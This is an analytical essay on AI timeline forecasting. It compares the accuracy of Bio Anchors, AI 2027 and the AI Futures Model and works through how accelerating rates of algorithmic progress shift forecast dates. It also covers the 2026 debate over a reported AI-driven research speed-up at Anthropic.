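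*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* used the 16-month halving time without adjusting it and predicted a gain of 100x to 1,000x between 2020 and 2030. At 3x a year, the gain would have reached the top of that range in late 2026. A commenter objected that savings on a solved problem don't carry over to unsolved ones, which is close to Cotra's argument for slowing the rate. The objection persuaded the writer, who later added a note expressing less confidence in algorithmic progress. This change moved the forecast further from what happened.

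### AI 2027, a forecast that ran ahead

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, depicts AI systems that automate coding at the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. Davidson's model also includes AI-driven research, but in *AI 2027* that research speeds up much sooner.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted in their AI 2027 scenario. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%.

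The individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. The forecasters had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Compute grew mostly at the predicted pace, although the forecasters doubt that any company had completed a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's.

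Two of the results show how hard it is to grade these forecasts. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04x the pace the forecasters intended to predict, but only 0.66x the pace of the curve they published, because they had drawn the graph wrongly. AI's contribution to AI research was also behind schedule, but mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025. By the end of 2025, it had reached roughly the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. At least part of the error therefore came from setting the starting level too high. Cotra's starting level was also wrong, but in the opposite direction.

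The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February, or 84% for the median prediction, but they consider that less informative.

If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a later window, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in training compute and research staff would slow. These delays are fairly small for a scenario that predicts such rapid progress, though its boldest predictions are about dates still to come.

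### Do the errors lean one way?

On the rate of algorithmic progress alone, the early errors all lean the same way.

| Forecast | Assumed algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.2x–1.4x |
| *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, 2020 | 1.6x–2.0x |
| Hobbhahn, 2022: best guess | 1.5x–1.7x |
| Hobbhahn, 2022: aggressive | 1.7x–2.0x |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (image classification only) | 1.5x |
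| Davidson, 2023 | 1.2x |
| Later estimate for 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 3x (1.8x–6.3x) |

These six mistakes are less damning than they look because they are not independent. Cotra and *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* both started from the experiment by Hernandez and Brown, and forecasters in the tournament predicted how its results would continue. If the experiment's estimate of progress was too slow, every forecast built on it would be too slow as well. The later estimate is also uncertain, and a few of the higher guesses overlap with the bottom of its range.

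Forecasts of overall AI progress have been too slow or too fast, depending on their assumptions. Cotra's forecast was too slow because she assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than in her source and then level off. The superforecasters assumed only modest increases in spending, and their forecast was even slower. Lifland and Kokotajlo assumed that AI was already helping researchers substantially, and their forecast was too fast. Forecasters in one survey about 2025 erred in both directions. They expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

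This record gives some support to checking each forecast for a low rate taken from an old benchmark, a ceiling that progress has already reached, or a speed-up that nobody has measured. It gives little support to a general rule that AI will arrive sooner than the models predict.

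## How a changing rate moves forecast dates

Cotra's forecast started from too low a rate of algorithmic progress, and it may also have missed an acceleration after 2024. Either error would make the forecast date too late, by an amount a forecaster can calculate. The wrong starting rate matters far more when the threshold is near, but a missed acceleration matters more the further away the threshold is.

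### The correction

Let G be the gap, in OOM, between the largest effective compute available today and the amount some capability requires. Let v be the present growth of effective compute in OOM a year, and k the curvature, or yearly change in that growth. After T years, effective compute has grown by vT + ½kT², so the arrival time solves

G = vT + ½kT²

which gives

T = (√(v² + 2kG) − v) / k

When k is close to zero, this reduces to the usual G / v.

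Forecasters can't observe v directly, so they usually fit a straight line to the past W years. If the rate has been rising steadily, it was v − kW at the start of that window and is v now. A line through evenly spaced data has a slope halfway between the two:

fitted rate = v − kW/2

The fitted rate is therefore the true rate from half a window ago. A longer window averages out more noise but gives an older rate. A forecaster who extends the fitted line starts with a rate that is too low by kW/2, then holds it fixed while the true rate keeps rising.

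### An example

Suppose training compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency now grows 3x a year, so the combined rate v is 0.65 + 0.48 = 1.13 OOM a year. Suppose also that the algorithmic rate has been rising by k = 0.05 OOM a year, every year. That rate would then have been about 1.2x a year eight years ago, and one year from now it would be about 3.4x a year. The 0.05 is illustrative, because nobody has measured k with any confidence.

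A line fitted to the past eight years has a slope of 1.13 − 0.20 = 0.93 OOM a year. The table shows how many years it takes to close each of three gaps under each assumption. In the last column, k is −0.05, so algorithmic progress slows until it stops.

| Gap | Line fitted to the past 8 years | Today's true rate, held fixed | Rate keeps rising | Rate falls instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOM | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
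| 6 OOM | 6.4 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 12 OOM | 12.9 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 14.9 |

For the 12 OOM gap, the fitted line gives a date four years too late. Using an out-of-date rate accounts for 2.3 of those years, and ignoring the rate's continued rise accounts for the other 1.7. For the 3 OOM gap, the same two mistakes delay the forecast date by about seven months and two months, respectively.

Using the wrong starting rate makes the wait 21% longer for any gap. Acceleration has little effect on short waits because the rate has little time to change. It shortens the wait by 5% for a gap of 3 orders of magnitude, 10% for 6 and 16% for 12. When the acceleration k is small, it shortens the wait by roughly kG²/(2v³) years, where G is the gap and v is the starting rate, so doubling the gap nearly quadruples the reduction.

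If progress has been accelerating, the newest models sit above the end of the fitted line. A forecaster who extends the line from its endpoint, instead of from the newest model, also makes a smaller error by starting kW²/12 OOM too low. In the example this is 0.27 OOM, which moves the 12 OOM forecast from 12.9 years to 13.2.

The curvature, k, could be much larger if AI takes over the research. In Chan and colleagues' explosive case, k starts at about 0.6. At this example's growth rates, that would put the 12 OOM threshold 4.7 years away, even if k never grew.

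### Slowing costs more than speeding up saves

With k at −0.05, the rate of algorithmic progress falls to zero after 9.5 years, having added 2.3 OOM. The example then holds the rate at zero rather than letting it go negative, because researchers don't forget the methods they already have. Compute has added 6.2 OOM by then, and compute alone takes another 5.3 years to add the remaining 3.5. Arrival comes 4.3 years later than at a fixed rate, whereas with k at +0.05 it came only 1.7 years earlier.

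A slowdown delays the forecast date more than an equal acceleration brings it forward, because a longer wait gives the rate more time to fall, while a shorter one gives it less time to rise. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely should expect an average wait of 11.9 years for the 12 OOM gap, compared with 10.6 years at a fixed rate, even though the average k is zero.

When progress is slowing, a fit to past data makes the forecast date too early instead of too late. A fit to eight years of data would give 1.33 OOM a year and a wait of 9.0 years to close the 12 OOM gap, which is almost six years too short.

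If the rate stepped up once and then held steady, as it appears to have done in the public capability scores since 2024, k is zero from now on and the column that holds today's rate fixed is the correct one. But the slope of a least-squares line fitted to the eight years to December 2026 would reflect only about a quarter of a rate change that happened in April 2024. Fitting a shorter window would capture more of the change, though the estimate would be noisier. Adding a curvature term would create a different error, because it would project a step that has already happened as a continuing rise in the rate.

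### When nobody knows the requirement

At 1.13 OOM a year, each extra OOM in the requirement delays the forecast date by about 11 months. An error of 2 OOM in G therefore moves the date as much as curvature does over the 12 OOM gap. Cotra's anchors for the requirement ranged over 13 OOM, much more than that 2 OOM error.

Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model deals with this by treating the training compute requirement as a probability distribution. Epoch asked how much of an AI system's output a judge would need to read to tell it reliably from a human expert's, on a task such as writing a scientific paper. Its staff's guesses had an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and a scaling law converts such lengths into training compute. The forecasting model draws a requirement, growth rates and limits at random many times, and each time records the year when effective compute first exceeds the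 requirement.

The 10th percentile was 2025, the median 2029 and the 90th percentile 2084. The later half of the distribution is so long because the model limits both spending and total algorithmic gains, with a median limit on algorithmic gains of about 5 orders of magnitude beyond 2023. When a simulation draws a high compute requirement, growth has often become very slow before effective compute reaches it.

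The example shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. If the gap could be anything from 3 to 12 orders of magnitude, the possible arrival dates span 8.0 years at a fixed rate, 6.4 years if the rate rises and 12.1 years if it falls. Acceleration therefore brings the late dates in a forecast forward the most and hardly changes the early ones.

### Counting the same gain twice

Adding the growth of compute to the growth of algorithmic efficiency assumes that the two are independent. But Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that measured algorithmic progress includes 0.39 times the growth of compute. If compute grows 4.5x a year, then 0.25 of the 0.48 OOM of algorithmic progress in the example comes from compute growth, and only 0.22 comes from new methods.

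Suppose that compute growth falls to 2x a year. The part of algorithmic progress that depends on compute would slow too, so total growth would be 0.64 OOM a year and the 12 OOM threshold would be 18.7 years away. A forecaster who kept algorithmic progress at 3x a year would put it 15.4 years away. The size of this difference is uncertain because the 0.39 figure comes from very small models.

A surge in spending creates the opposite problem, because a forecaster who projects faster spending and also adds a positive k from the efficiency data would count part of the surge twice.

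A forecast can similarly count AI's help with research twice. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, found this kind of error in its own forecasting model. The model assumed that effective compute had been growing only as fast as it would have without AI's help. But that help had contributed to the rise in capability, so the model overestimated how much capability each order of magnitude of effective compute added. It then added AI's help to future growth, which made the forecast too early. The group corrected the error in August 2026.

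### A forecast that calculates its own curvature

The AI Futures Model simulates the causes of a changing rate instead of setting k directly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes several of these causes. Chips, money or recruits may run short, which would bend the trend downwards, while AI's help with research bends it upwards. The same growth in effective compute might also lengthen time horizons faster and faster, because an AI that can do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon.

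The simulation runs in three stages:

- It first predicts when AI will fully automate coding at an AI company. The milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- It then follows "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human in taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.
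- The last stage simulates AI systems improving themselves. Progress may explode or fizzle out, depending on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

When the group replaced its 2025 model with this one, its median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, more because of modelling changes than new data. The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, so the group was in effect predicting less acceleration over the next few years. Within a year, evidence from inside Anthropic suggested a larger speedup.

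### Three revisions in 2026

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The first three rows give medians. In November, all the forecasters thought the later, harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027. The forecasts since August explicitly assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

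The April revision changed both v and G. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. New models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, so these changes mostly corrected a rate that had been too low. Over ten doublings, the change from 5.5 months to 4 brings the forecast date forward by 15 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace.

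By August the forecasters trusted time horizons less, because it was unclear which finite horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement: company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

In their simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x, assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part that AI adds. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

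The starting level is the most disputed input, since METR's experiment with software developers measured an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.2x would delay the date by about a year, to May 2029. Shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months, the figure the forecasters get from Anthropic's staff surveys after correcting for one unusually strong model, would bring the date forward to November 2027. The surveys might exaggerate uplift, which would distort its measured growth unless the exaggeration stayed about the same over time.

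Kokotajlo found it reassuring that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date for his parameters. But he had chosen those parameters by judgement, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have leaned towards values that confirmed their views. The update also calls it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines capability, a simplification that the correction formula also depends on.

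Their wide forecast ranges reflect uncertainty about the requirement and the growth rate. Lifland's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070. Kokotajlo's range between the same percentiles was narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030.

### November and the 4% surprise

In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) respond to METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate that AI's help alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. A speed-up of at least 1.7x by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, which was the most aggressive.

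They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

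The research taste method assumes that AI's help will not speed up progress any further, yet it still gives a date in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously put the median for this milestone at about the end of 2028, so most of the change comes from a higher current rate. Moving to the conditioned model brings the date forward by another five to seven months, but some of that shift comes from a better starting point rather than a rising rate, because most of the surviving simulations also start with better research taste. The milestone is now so close in these forecasts that a rising rate has little time to change the date, as with the 3 OOM gap in the example. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, in which the starting level also mattered about as much as the growth rate.

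The simple methods agree fairly well, but the automation shares, METR's data and the staff reports, which make up much of their evidence, all come from Anthropic. If Anthropic was catching up with its rivals during the period, that would make the dates from several of the methods too early.

The February date has a more specific weakness because Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping the old model and discarding the simulations that didn't match the 1.7x speed-up. The unusual simulations that remain are the right guide if a real feedback loop caused the speed-up, but if something outside the model caused it, they are extreme cases that happen to produce the right number. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 makes the forecast later, because it removes many simulations in which the speed-up was smaller in May and then rose sharply.

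Conditioning on the 1.7x speed-up also means assuming it is real. Suppose a forecaster had thought a speed-up that large was 4% likely, and that METR had a 10% chance of reporting one if it hadn't happened. Assuming METR would certainly detect a real one, the probability that the reported speed-up is real is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10), or 29%. If the chance of a false report were 1%, that probability would be 81%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the update depends on trust in METR's report, from which Anthropic removed the most informative evidence.

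Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### Who thinks the update is too large

METR's findings alarmed much of the AI safety community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as writing that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But the article reports that even in this community, most people still expect the most extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

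TheZvi finds the shorter dates reasonable but thinks they should not have surprised people. The companies had already been describing fast internal progress, so anyone who made a major revision to their forecast in November had probably made a mistake earlier. On that view, the <4% figure reflects a problem with the model more than an unexpected change in the world.

The most detailed objection comes from Karthik Tadepalli, who changed his mind after largely endorsing METR's findings in an earlier explainer. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an important cause but did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic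 very probably did expand its experimental compute, since a company should give its researchers more compute when they become more productive.

Tadepalli expects experimental compute to have mattered roughly as much as AI's help. If the two contributed equally to a doubling and nothing else did, each would account for 1.4x, and AI's share would be well below the 1.7x in the November forecast. AI could still have caused the speed-up indirectly if it was the reason for buying the compute. But extra compute costs money each time, so the gain would not compound as gains from better AI researchers might.

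Tadepalli also tests the claim that AI makes each Anthropic researcher 7 times as fast, which the earlier explainer used to account for most of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, a company with that speed-up would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its AI. The model assumes that making people faster is worth much more than hiring more of them, so a fiftyfold cut in staff is equivalent to losing a speed-up of only about 7x, roughly the square root of 50. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up only 40% of headcount to keep their AI. By the same rule, AI makes each of them about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the true effect at Anthropic is larger, but not by much.

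The OpenAI answers make it hard to use the much larger self-reports as support for the 1.7x, though they can't show that Anthropic's speed-up is small. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has largely closed the public gap with its rivals, although its internal data show less acceleration than Anthropic's. If AI's help already determined which company leads, the companies with the strongest internal models should have been widening their lead.

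Tadepalli's remaining objection is that even after AI automates AI research, progress in other fields may depend on collecting data that AI companies don't have, or on tasks with no clear measure of success. METR's report contains no evidence about this, so it could support an earlier date for a Superhuman AI Researcher without supporting an equally early date for AI that beats experts at everything.

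Naam disputes the starting level as well as the growth rate. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projections based on capability scores and METR's time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. If that gap stayed constant, a 33-fold error would mean a delay of about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. METR had already estimated that an expert might finish its tasks up to ten times as fast as the programmers it timed, which could account for much of the gap. Naam's evidence that the length of real tasks AI can complete is also growing more slowly would matter more, because that delay would keep increasing. It mainly affects forecasts that rely on time horizons, which the AI Futures Project had given less weight than uplift since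 August.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but question whether the acceleration can sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their work as showing that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. If growing budgets explain most of the speed-up, v stays higher for as long as budgets keep growing at the new pace, but spending growth would have to keep rising for k to stay positive.

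The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the opposing case in the same article. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, offers many easy gains that people have missed and that enormous persistence can find, so AI research could improve just as suddenly. But AI agents can check a proof with little compute, while they usually have to train a model to test a new training method.
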